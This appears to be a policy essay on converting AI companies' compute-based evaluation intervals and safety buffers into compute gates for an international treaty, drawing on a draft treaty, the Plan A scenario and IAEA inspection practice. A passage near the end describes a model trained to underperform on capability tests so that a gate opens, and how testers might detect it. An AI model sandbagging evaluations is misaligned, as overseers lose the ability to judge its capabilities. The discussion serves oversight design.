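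OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in response to the Code and to a Californian law on the same subject. The framework gives no compute multiple. It says OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests at appropriate trigger points, which may include the release of an updated model or a reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. The second trigger has a weakness, since tests are one of the main ways to find out whether the risks have changed.

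OpenAI promises to incorporate "appropriate safety margins", again with no figure. Its only example is that it has treated models as crossing a danger threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4. This is a cautious way to handle a bad measurement, but it makes the size of the margin depend on how unsure the testers are. OpenAI also correctly treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, but scheduling the next test requires adding some number to that bound.

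A loose calendar interval remains. For its most capable models, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its report to the AI Office. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is coming within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. In METR's example, the developer goes further and repeats the full assessment every six months, with similar exceptions.

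OpenAI describes this document as the public summary of its framework under the Code, so the version it gives the AI Office could contain more detail. Anyone outside the AI Office who wanted to use the EU's system as a precedent for a treaty would not know whether that system contains any numbers.

### A draft treaty with a fixed ceiling

Scher and colleagues take the opposite approach in their draft treaty. They point out that arms control agreements often use numerical caps to prevent disputes over what vaguer language means. Two rival governments could argue for years about whether a safety margin was "appropriate". In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a numerical cap, limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

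The draft has three limits.

| Limit | What it applies to | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Any training run | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing |
| 10^23 FLOP | Further training of models that predate the treaty | Prohibited |
| 10^24 FLOP | New training runs | Prohibited, apart from authorised exceptions such as medical AI |

The middle limit addresses improvements to existing models, which a cap on new training runs would miss. Developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and the weights of many are public. Governments can't stop people from using those models, but they might be able to stop anyone from improving them much.

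The limit seems about right for 2025, but only just. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying R1-Zero, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The reinforcement learning took 3.75 percent of that, or about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which is roughly 10 percent over the limit, so the treaty would have blocked it. A slightly more efficient method would have fitted under the limit, even though reasoning can bring large gains.

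Scher and colleagues set the training ceiling at 10^24 FLOP partly to provide "a buffer against algorithmic progress". They don't give the buffer's size, but their figures allow an estimate. The ceiling is a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 and a fifth of that used to train gpt-oss-120B. If algorithms become 3x more efficient each year, new models trained at the ceiling would match DeepSeek-V3 after a year and gpt-oss-120B after a year and a half. Scher and colleagues did not think either model was dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, so the real margin is wider by an unknown amount.

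A single discovery could also use up much of the buffer. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. They would therefore restrict research as well. Runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, and states would ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence. The draft's rules are meant to keep the buffer from shrinking, whereas the companies tried to test often enough to notice when it had shrunk.

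A technical body proposes changes to the treaty's limits, and the United States and China, the initial members of the treaty's executive council, can each veto them. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the technical body can change a limit immediately. That change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, and either government can block approval.

The articles that set and amend the limits contain no rule for when the ceiling should rise. They do not specify a test that models must pass, the size of the next increase, or how far the ceiling must stay below a dangerous level. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions entirely, including a field of alignment research with years of successes, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. Most of these conditions concern whether people could control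 a more capable system, so finding no dangerous capabilities in the latest round of tests would not meet them.

Testing has a role below the ceiling. The technical body could ask for copies of a partly trained model, pause a run that showed worrying abilities, and use evaluations of permitted models to adjust the limits. But the range from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP covers a 100-fold increase, which would have required four rounds of tests under Anthropic's 4x rule. The draft also leaves monitoring details to an annex that has not yet been written.

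The proposal for a "staged" agreement could also be mistaken for a compute gate. Its stages begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and lead up to the full halt. They are political steps toward agreeing on the ceiling, and none of them provides a way to go beyond it.

### Plan A lets the limit rise

In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario laying out Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI keeps improving for much of that time because the two governments raise their ceiling on capabilities together, as Astral Codex Ten explained.

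Rodriguez and Cox summarise an interview in which Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, gave some details of its pace. The main pause comes in the mid-2030s, at what he calls "top-expert-dominating AI", systems that are like humans but cheaper and faster. Nations then hold growth to one doubling a year through a cap-and-trade scheme for compute, agreeing on a total and trading permits for shares of it. The economy would still be growing by about 85 percent a year in 2032–33.

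A cap that doubles each year limits only the compute used for training, but effective compute also grows as algorithms improve. If algorithms improved 3x a year, effective compute would grow 6x a year, as much as Google DeepMind's whole buffer, and a 4x increase would take about nine months. If algorithms improved 27x a year, as in the faster of the two illustrative scenarios, a 4x increase would take about four months. Annual negotiations over the number of permits would then be too infrequent to serve as the only test dates.

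Plan A's stopping point is a level of ability, AI that outperforms top experts, so the parties would need a warning threshold below it. That level is also beyond several companies' danger thresholds, because such AI could automate AI research. Plan A relies on joint control of data centres to make it tolerable. The buffer for the pause itself is the gap between top-expert AI and superintelligence, which nobody has measured.

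Few such plans estimate the remaining risk, but Kokotajlo does. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if the world follows Plan A, and considers every alternative worse. Spread evenly over ten years, that is about 1.6 percent a year, far above even the loosest limit that Anderson-Samways and colleagues found in other industries. It would be hard to say that a limit set this way has a safety margin in the ordinary sense, but the gap is not a reason to reject Plan A, because Kokotajlo is comparing it with an uncontrolled race.

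A commentary, *Plan A by AI 2040*, raises a different worry about stopping there. It argues that if the deal collapses after years of controlled growth, the race to superintelligence would be much faster and more dangerous than if there had never been a deal. The computing capacity accumulated by then might remove a shortage that would have prevented a sudden explosion in AI capabilities. The commentary also points out that lie detectors for AI become reliable only in 2037 in the scenario, so governments would have to judge very capable systems without them for the first years of the pause.

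The objection applies to any compute gate. Each approved step reduces how much further a country would have to go if it broke the agreement, and the chips it would need may already be in its data centres.

### Waiting periods and growth limits

By late 2026, debate in the United States had turned to the pace of AI progress. A discussion draft in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Unlike an evaluation interval, which limits growth between tests, such a rule would limit growth per year. The government would have to choose a measure of growth, and capability indices and pretraining loss gave quite different results for 2026. Most of the draft's provisions would also not take effect for 18 months. If effective compute grows 9x a year, it would grow 27x in that time.

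Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, along with a power to block models. A waiting period is easy to verify and requires no estimate of effective compute. Its effect on the safety buffer depends on which activities have to wait.

| Length of wait | Growth if training continues (at 9x / 81x a year) | Growth from better algorithms alone (at 3x / 27x a year) |
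|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 1.4x / 2.1x | 1.2x / 1.7x |
| 90 days | 1.7x / 3.0x | 1.3x / 2.3x |

If a rule delays only a model's release, the developer can spend those 90 days training a successor. Even at the slower rate, effective compute would grow by more than the 1.5x slack in Anthropic's 2023 rule. The delay would make the public safer from the model under review, but the developer might already have a more dangerous one that a thief could steal.

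The period becomes more useful if the next large training run has to wait too, because testers would then get two or three months to study a model before training went further, compared with 20 days in the earlier example of a 100-day run. Researchers would still find better algorithms in the meantime, so the next run would start from a somewhat higher level.

A waiting period alone does not limit how much effective compute can increase from one model to the next. A company could wait 90 days and then train a model with 20x as much. The power to block models would help only if someone used it before or during that run, based on tests that could measure how close the last model was to danger. Combined with a maximum step, the wait would serve the same purpose as the pause during testing in the interval rule.

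In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei announced that Anthropic would impose a shorter wait on itself, of 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This wait addresses a different danger, that a model nobody has properly examined will speed up work on its successor. Two weeks is enough for automated tests and some expert red-teaming, but far too short for the laboratory trials that Anthropic found inconclusive even after months.

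### Capping research before danger is close

The AI Futures Project would instead cap the compute that companies can spend on capabilities research. Companies use compute to run experiments that help them find better algorithms, and these raise effective compute even when training compute is fixed. If a research cap slowed algorithmic progress from 3x a year to 1.7x, effective compute under a fixed training limit would take about 30 months to grow 4x, instead of 15.

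The AI Futures Project's estimate of what Anthropic's pause achieved helps to explain the appeal. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) estimates that delaying the company's next pretraining run, while smaller-scale research continued, postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Delaying one company's largest run seems to gain very little time if its smaller-scale research continues.

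However, a research cap is harder to define than a waiting period. The same experiment can make a model both more capable and easier to control, and companies would have a strong incentive to label it safety work. It is also unclear how much a cap would slow progress, since researchers with less compute might choose their experiments more carefully. A cap would make any given test interval safer by slowing the approach to the danger threshold, but it can't replace the tests because it doesn't show where that threshold is or how dangerous a model is.

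The AI Futures Project also argues that a rule that stops developers only near a dangerous level may stop them too late. Stopping could take months. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, would give states 120 days after it came into force to find their larger clusters of AI chips and move them into monitored facilities. In that time, effective compute would grow 2.1x at a rate of 9x a year, or 4.2x at 81x a year.

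If governments adopted Anthropic's original numbers and waited for a warning before building these controls, a model could, in the worst case, grow almost 4x past the warning level before a test detected it. After another 120 days of growth, it would be at 8x or 17x, well past the danger threshold of 6x, even if the test worked and everyone responded as fast as the treaty required. A mechanism already in place that could halt training within days would avoid most of this growth, so the argument is strongest against plans that postpone building one.

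Development might also be halted too late if AI speeds up AI research. Growth would then likely be fastest just when models are closest to the danger threshold, and a safety buffer calculated from earlier years would be too small. Scher and colleagues add that once a dangerous system exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as how they train new ones, which requires much more intrusive inspection. They would rather set a conservative limit early than risk overshooting.

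Supporters of capability-triggered rules can reply that an early cap holds back medical research, software and everything else that a harmless model could do, possibly for years, on the basis of a guess. The coalition that METR hoped to build around if-then rules is harder to build around a cap that applies whatever the tests find. Even Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by capability if anyone could predict it.

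Governments could also set the trigger further below the danger threshold. In the example above, they could keep the 4x interval, allow for 120 days of braking, and put the trigger more than 17x below the threshold instead of 6x. At growth of 9x a year, that would give them about 15 months between the trigger and the danger threshold. The EU's requirement to act on risks that a developer can foresee also supports an earlier trigger, but it doesn't specify a number.

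This is a good answer in principle, and it lets harmless models keep improving. But it needs a test that can distinguish a model 17x below danger from one 6x below, and Anthropic gave up making confident predictions even at 6x. Until such a test exists, a research cap or a fixed ceiling has the practical advantage of slowing growth even when the tests are wrong. It would also give testers more time to improve their methods before models reach the level at which those methods have to work.

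## Turning a company interval into a treaty gate

A compute gate needs a compute ceiling and rules for spacing tests. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a ceiling but no rule for raising it. Rules for spacing tests appeared in the company policies, which set no ceiling. No published design seems to combine the two, so the conversions and adaptations below are inferences from the company rules, except where a named source proposes them.

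### The inequality at a gate

The condition for a safe rule, P × E × G × I < B, applies to treaties as well as companies. At a treaty gate, nobody trains past the limit until the test results are available, so growth during testing (G) falls to 1. Anthropic's 4x interval (I) and 6x buffer (B) would then leave the full 1.5x of slack for missed ability (E) and later gains (P).

That slack is small. If testers underestimate a model by 1.3x, a later gain of 1.16x would break the rule, and halting large training runs wouldn't prevent such a gain.

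Halting training at a gate doesn't prevent theft either. Someone has to store the latest model during months of tests, and a thief who copies the weights can keep improving them outside the treaty. If the parties have overestimated how much effective compute it takes to make a model dangerous, every warning will come too late, however long they stop to test.

### From effective compute to raw operations

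Chips are easier to count than most things in AI development. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that one company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. It also warns that developers' own reports can't replace outside verification.

If inspectors know how many chips a facility has and how long they ran, they can calculate the most compute a training run could have used. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips need about a week to perform 10^22 operations. Their draft counts operations either as 16-bit equivalents or in the format the developer used, whichever gives the higher total, so a developer can't lower its count by switching formats.

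Effective compute also depends on the developer's algorithms, which inspectors can't count. Suppose the last tested model used the full raw limit, and the parties raise that limit by a factor R after t years. If algorithms become a times as efficient each year, effective compute can grow by R × a^t. To keep that growth within the interval I, the parties need

R × a^t ≤ I.

If the interval is 4x, gates are a year apart and algorithms improve 3x a year, R is at most 4/3, or about 1.33. The limit could then rise from 10^24 FLOP to at most 1.33 × 10^24 FLOP, because better algorithms would account for the rest of the 4x. The table gives the largest raw step in other cases, also with a 4x interval.

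| Algorithmic gain per year | Gates 3 months apart | Gates 6 months apart | Gates 12 months apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x (historical trend) | 3.0x | 2.3x | 1.33x |
| 10x (rumoured rate inside AI companies) | 2.2x | 1.3x | 0.40x |
| 27x (faster illustrative scenario) | 1.8x | 0.77x | 0.15x |

A figure below 1 means the parties would have to *lower* the raw limit to stay within the interval. At 3x a year, this happens when gates are more than about 15 months apart.

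The parties would be wise to choose a cautious value for a, since progress is uneven. Another discovery on the scale of the transformer (7.2x) would exceed a 4x interval with no increase in training compute, and Scher and colleagues warn that one may come with little notice.

The formula limits growth between tests but not the pace of progress. With yearly gates, effective compute can grow 4x a year. With gates every three months, it can grow 4x four times, or 256x a year, and still comply at every step. A company is unlikely to run into this problem because it can't afford to scale that fast. But two governments that had held back their industries for years might have plenty of spare chips, so a treaty would also need a minimum time between gates or an annual cap.

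### Measuring what algorithms add

Inspectors don't have to rely entirely on a forecast of *a*. The draft treaty requires developers to hand over their training code, training data and an estimate of total compute before any run above 10^22 FLOP, and to provide copies of the partly trained model on request. With that access, the treaty's technical body could measure a new model's loss on private text that the body holds, and compare it with the loss of reference models trained by an older method. The body would then not depend on each company's private loss curve, though it would still need capability tests to detect gains from post-training.

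Plan A would give inspectors even more information. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the plan, data centres that train frontier models would publish their architectures and training methods, while those that serve customers would stay private. Inspectors could then see why one model needed less compute than another, but every competitor could too, so the most efficient methods would spread quickly.

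Another approach would use the draft treaty's list of approved techniques, which covers data curation as well as model design. If the list didn't change between gates, *a* would stay close to 1 for runs above 10^22 FLOP, and the raw limit could rise by almost the full 4x. Before approving a new technique, the technical body would measure its gain and reduce the next step by that factor, so a technique worth 2x would leave room for a 2x increase in raw compute.

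Scher and colleagues don't propose using the list this way, because they want it to keep new methods out. Small experiments would also understate the gain from techniques that help large models most, such as mixture of experts. Inspectors would have to check the figure again during the first large run and have the power to stop that run.

Better algorithms also weaken the treaty's lower threshold. The draft requires no approval for runs below 10^22 FLOP. If algorithms improve 3x a year, a run just under that level could match one of today's 10^24 runs in a little over four years. Barnett (2025) warns that nations may be unable to monitor all the relevant compute if dangerous capabilities come to require less of it. The draft's research restrictions are meant to prevent this, but if they only slowed algorithmic progress, the parties would have to lower the monitoring threshold as well as adjust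 the ceiling.

### The number of gates and the time at each one

The strictest treaty proposals would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, and the loosest above 10^27 FLOP. Counting only raw compute, going from the lower limit to the higher would take ten steps of 2x, five of 4x, or four of 6x. But the parties would have to add gates for any algorithmic progress along the way. The next table assumes that the increase takes five years and that algorithms improve 3x a year.

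| Interval | Gates, raw compute only | Gates, with better algorithms | Average time per gate | Time left after a three-month training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 10 | 18 | 3.3 months | 10 days |
| 4x | 5 | 9 | 6.7 months | 3.7 months |
| 6x | 4 | 7 | 8.6 months | 5.6 months |

Steps of 2x seem safest in theory, but would leave ten days to fine-tune a model, test it and get two governments to accept the results. Anthropic already had trouble with a three-month schedule, and lengthened it to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". If hurried testers underestimate a model's ability by a factor of 2, the error cancels the benefit of halving the step from 4x to 2x.

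A 6x interval would give testers more than five months, but the buffer would have to be 9x to leave the same margin as Anthropic's. The tests would then have to trigger a warning further below the danger threshold, where they are even harder to calibrate.

A slower climb would help more than either change. Over ten years, steps of 4x would require 13 gates, with about six months for tests at each one after a three-month training run. That might be long enough for the kind of laboratory trial that Anthropic ran, which took so long that newer models had overtaken the results. Anthropic found it hard to wait for such a trial while competing with other companies, but a treaty can make developers wait. The parties could also run quick automated tests halfway through each step and keep the slow ones for the gate.

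### Late and inconclusive results

A three-day delay like Anthropic's would matter more at a gate, where every developer might be waiting for the result. The parties would have to agree beforehand on what happens if a test is late.

OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* offers one possible answer, although it concerns the release of models in the United States rather than limits on training. A government body called CAISI would evaluate frontier models before release, but it couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that such a gate is only as binding as CAISI's capacity allows. A government could therefore weaken the gate by underfunding the evaluator.

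The draft treaty has the opposite default. A large run can't start until both American and Chinese inspectors approve it, so a late result would delay the run. This is safer, but it lets either country use delay as a bargaining tool. A country whose developers had fallen behind could keep asking for one more test until they caught up. To make this harder, the parties could agree on the tests and warning scores before the run begins, and require an inspector who refuses approval to cite one of those tests or scores.

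Agreed scores won't settle every case, because some results are ambiguous. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* argues that a treaty can make deliberate cheating unprofitable but can't stop people from interpreting unclear evidence in their own favor. For regulation within the United States, Lifland and colleagues suggest that several outside assessors with employee-level access estimate each company's risk, and that the government take a weighted average of their estimates. They expect companies to pressure the assessors. Governments could apply much more pressure, especially to their own citizens, so an international panel would need members whose careers did not depend on either side.

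The parties could respond to an inconclusive test by allowing a smaller step. If a model seems to be 12x below the danger level but could be only 4x below it, a 2x step would still leave a margin of at least 2x. But if the gates are six months apart and algorithms improve 3x a year, a 2x step allows raw compute to grow by only 1.15x. That would be close to a freeze, so governments that wanted faster progress would have a good reason to fund better tests.

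### Who may change the limit

OpenAI, which wrote and then withdrew its own evaluation interval, now argues that no lab should make decisions about the pace of AI alone. Under an international agreement, an agency or national regulators could make those decisions.

The essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes that an international agency set compute limits in discussion with the signatories, which would then become legally binding in each country. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* instead proposes that national regulators oversee developers and that an international agency certify the regulators. States without a certified system could not import advanced chips. Under this arrangement, governments would not have to show their most sensitive models to foreigners. But a lenient regulator might let its own country's developers pass a gate without proper scrutiny,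 so the agency would have to check individual test results as well as the regulator's procedures.

Whoever sets the limit will need to revise it often. LawAI, commenting on a Californian report about frontier models, recommends periodic reviews by a designated body with the necessary information and expertise. It considers compute thresholds a good initial filter and capability tests a promising complement. A compute gate would combine them in much the same way, using compute to determine when a test is due and the test result to determine whether the limit can rise.

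The draft treaty's voting rule would work badly for this purpose. A fixed limit on raw compute allows more effective compute each year as algorithms improve, so if a country vetoes a reduction, the limit becomes looser in practice instead of staying the same. Even an emergency cut after an algorithmic breakthrough would lapse after 30 days if either the United States or China opposed it.

A treaty could reverse this default by lowering the raw limit on a schedule unless both countries agreed to hold or raise it. If the limit fell by a factor of three each year, it would drop from 10^24 FLOP to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two. Each country would then need the other's consent to build more capable models, rather than to stop building them.

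Arms control offers some precedent for setting limits below what states already have. Scher and colleagues mention the 1991 START treaty, which required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than 4,000 warheads each. But those governments knew how many warheads they were giving up. A compute limit lowered in line with estimated algorithmic progress would be too strict if the estimate were too high, and governments might be reluctant to accept that risk.

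### Developers with different algorithms

A company compares each new model with its previous one, but an international gate covers companies with different algorithms. One company's model may therefore be a poor guide to what another could build with the same number of operations.

Suppose one developer trains a model at the compute limit, the model passes the tests, and the parties raise the limit by 2.3x after six months. If algorithms improve 3x a year, effective compute at the limit rises 4x. If a second developer's algorithms are twice as efficient as the first's, its first model at the new limit will have 8x the effective compute of the tested model. That exceeds a 6x buffer, even though both developers followed the rule.

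The obvious remedy is to require every developer to test its own model at the old limit before using the new one. This raises a harder problem if the second developer's model triggers a warning and the first one's doesn't. Holding back only the second developer, whose algorithms are more efficient, would let its rival, perhaps in another country, use more compute. Holding back both would make every company's progress depend on the most capable model in the world. Either rule would give developers a reason to hide how efficient their algorithms were.

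Developers would also be more likely to train right up to a treaty limit, since one that stops at half the permitted compute may fall behind. Under the company policies, a 4x increase triggered a test, and nothing required a company to get there quickly. Inspectors would have to meter runs near a treaty limit continuously, because 10,000 H100 chips at full speed can go from 10^24 to 1.33 × 10^24 FLOP in about nine hours.

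While they wait at the limit, developers would put more effort into whatever the limit doesn't count. The draft treaty counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training, which closes one large gap, but it doesn't count better prompts or longer reasoning. Lifland and colleagues point out that during a pause, companies could also use their idle chips to generate data for later training. The next run would then start with better data and produce a larger gain than the parties had allowed for. They suggest requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers during a pause. At a gate, this rule would let companies earn money while they waited, but auditors would have to verify that the customers were real and that the companies didn't train on the results.

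A company that wants a gate to open could also train its model to do badly on the tests. Lifland and colleagues think testers could probably detect this by fine-tuning the model on the tested skill and having automated auditors search the company's research for signs of such training. Their proposal assumes a government that wants to catch its own companies. Under a treaty, a government might help its companies hide the evidence, so the other side's testers would also need access to the model and the research records.

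### How the IAEA spaces its inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has dealt with a similar scheduling problem for decades. It inspects civilian nuclear facilities to check that states aren't diverting material to weapons, but it can't inspect every facility continuously. It therefore bases the time between inspections on how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a bomb. Its 2001 glossary calls this period the conversion time and sets a target for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion.

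| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Unirradiated compounds of these materials | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals apply to a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms. The agency assumes that the state already has the necessary facilities, has tested its processes and has built the non-nuclear parts.

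A compute gate could borrow the idea of shorter inspection intervals for more dangerous material from nuclear safeguards. Anthropic's 4x interval was the same whether a model was 100x or 7x below danger. If effective compute grows 9x a year, a model 20x below danger is about 16 months away from it, and a model 2x below is less than four months away. Inspectors could schedule tests based on these times, cautiously assuming, as the IAEA does, that a developer or thief already has everything else they need. For AI, this would include the best known fine-tuning and tools.

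The IAEA also chooses acceptable error rates in advance when it checks inventories of nuclear material. It uses a 90 percent chance of detection where it wants a high level of assurance and 20 percent where a low level is enough. It usually keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent or less. The companies' intervals came with no such figures, and a treaty with many gates would need them. If each of nine gates had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one needless halt would be 37 percent. With separate tests for four kinds of danger at each gate, and the same error rate for each test, it would be 84 percent. The parties would therefore need a way to reopen a gate after a mistaken warning, as Anthropic's 2023 policy provided, but someone other than the developer would have to decide that the warning was mistaken.

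The nuclear goals have worked less well than the table suggests. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, found 7 to 10 days a reasonable estimate of the time needed to turn metal into bomb parts, since Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He was puzzled that the IAEA nevertheless allowed itself a month to detect a diversion of metal. He also thought that even a month was too short for diplomacy, and that the agency might not have time to report to its board and the UN Security Council. Inspections were less frequent than the goals required because resources were limited and member states resisted.

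Treaty drafters should take Cochran's objection seriously, because a warning is useful only if there is time to act on it. At a compute gate, a halt is already in force when the test results arrive, which gives the parties an advantage over nuclear inspectors who discover that material is missing. The parties lose this advantage if a developer ignores the halt or someone steals the weights.

Resources may also affect which goals the inspectors meet. The Washington think tank FDD (2017) reports that when the IAEA evaluated its own work, it gave more weight to whether inspectors had accounted for the quantity of material than to whether they had done so on time. Anthropic similarly put the quality of its tests ahead of its schedule. At a gate, inspectors can safely put quality ahead of schedule only if training stops until they finish.

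The comparison with nuclear safeguards fails in several ways. One is that conversion times depend on chemistry and metallurgy, which change slowly; the IAEA's 2022 glossary lists the same times as the 2001 edition. The time from a warning to a dangerous model depends instead on the pace of research, and it halves if that pace doubles.

Inspectors can also weigh plutonium, but nobody knows how much effective compute makes a model dangerous. Even with plutonium, experts disagree about how much is needed for a bomb. Cochran's organisation argued that the IAEA's quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were about eight times too high. An error of that size in the danger threshold for compute would exceed Anthropic's 6x buffer.

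Theft of model weights is also harder to detect than theft of plutonium, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place. When plutonium is stolen, inspectors can look for a shortfall in the accounts.

The IAEA also allows longer detection times in states where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities. This makes sense when the danger comes from cheating, but an honest developer can still train past a danger threshold by accident. A clean record would therefore justify fewer searches for hidden chips, but not longer gaps between capability tests.

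### Which parts could carry over

The verdicts in this table are inferences from the company record, the draft treaty and the nuclear comparison. No developer or treaty drafter has endorsed them as a set.

| Feature of the company rules | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A buffer wider than the interval | Transfers | The arithmetic is the same whoever sets the rule |
| Tests partway through training | Transfers | A thief can steal an unfinished model, and one run can cover more than a whole interval |
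| A pause after a warning | Transfers with changes | Training should stop before the results arrive, so that late tests don't use up the buffer |
| Effective compute as the unit | Transfers with changes | Inspectors can limit raw compute, but must correct for algorithms using shared tests and access to code |
| A calendar limit between tests | Transfers with changes | Existing models need retesting even while the gate is shut, and new gates need a minimum spacing |
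| A way to resume after a false alarm | Transfers with changes | Many gates make false alarms likely, but the developer should not decide which warnings were false |
| Safety margins based on forecasts | Transfers with changes | The parties need to agree on error rates and methods before they see the results |
| The specific figures of 2x, 4x and 6x | Does not transfer | The companies published no derivation, and Anthropic could not confidently establish its 6x buffer |
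| Tests run and judged by the developer | Does not transfer | Rival states have no reason to trust them, and the developer gains if the gate opens |
| Freedom to rewrite the rule alone | Does not transfer | The other parties would be restraining their own developers in return for a promise that could change |
| Permission to continue if rivals do | Does not transfer | Each side could use suspected cheating as an excuse, so the treaty needs a common procedure for violations |
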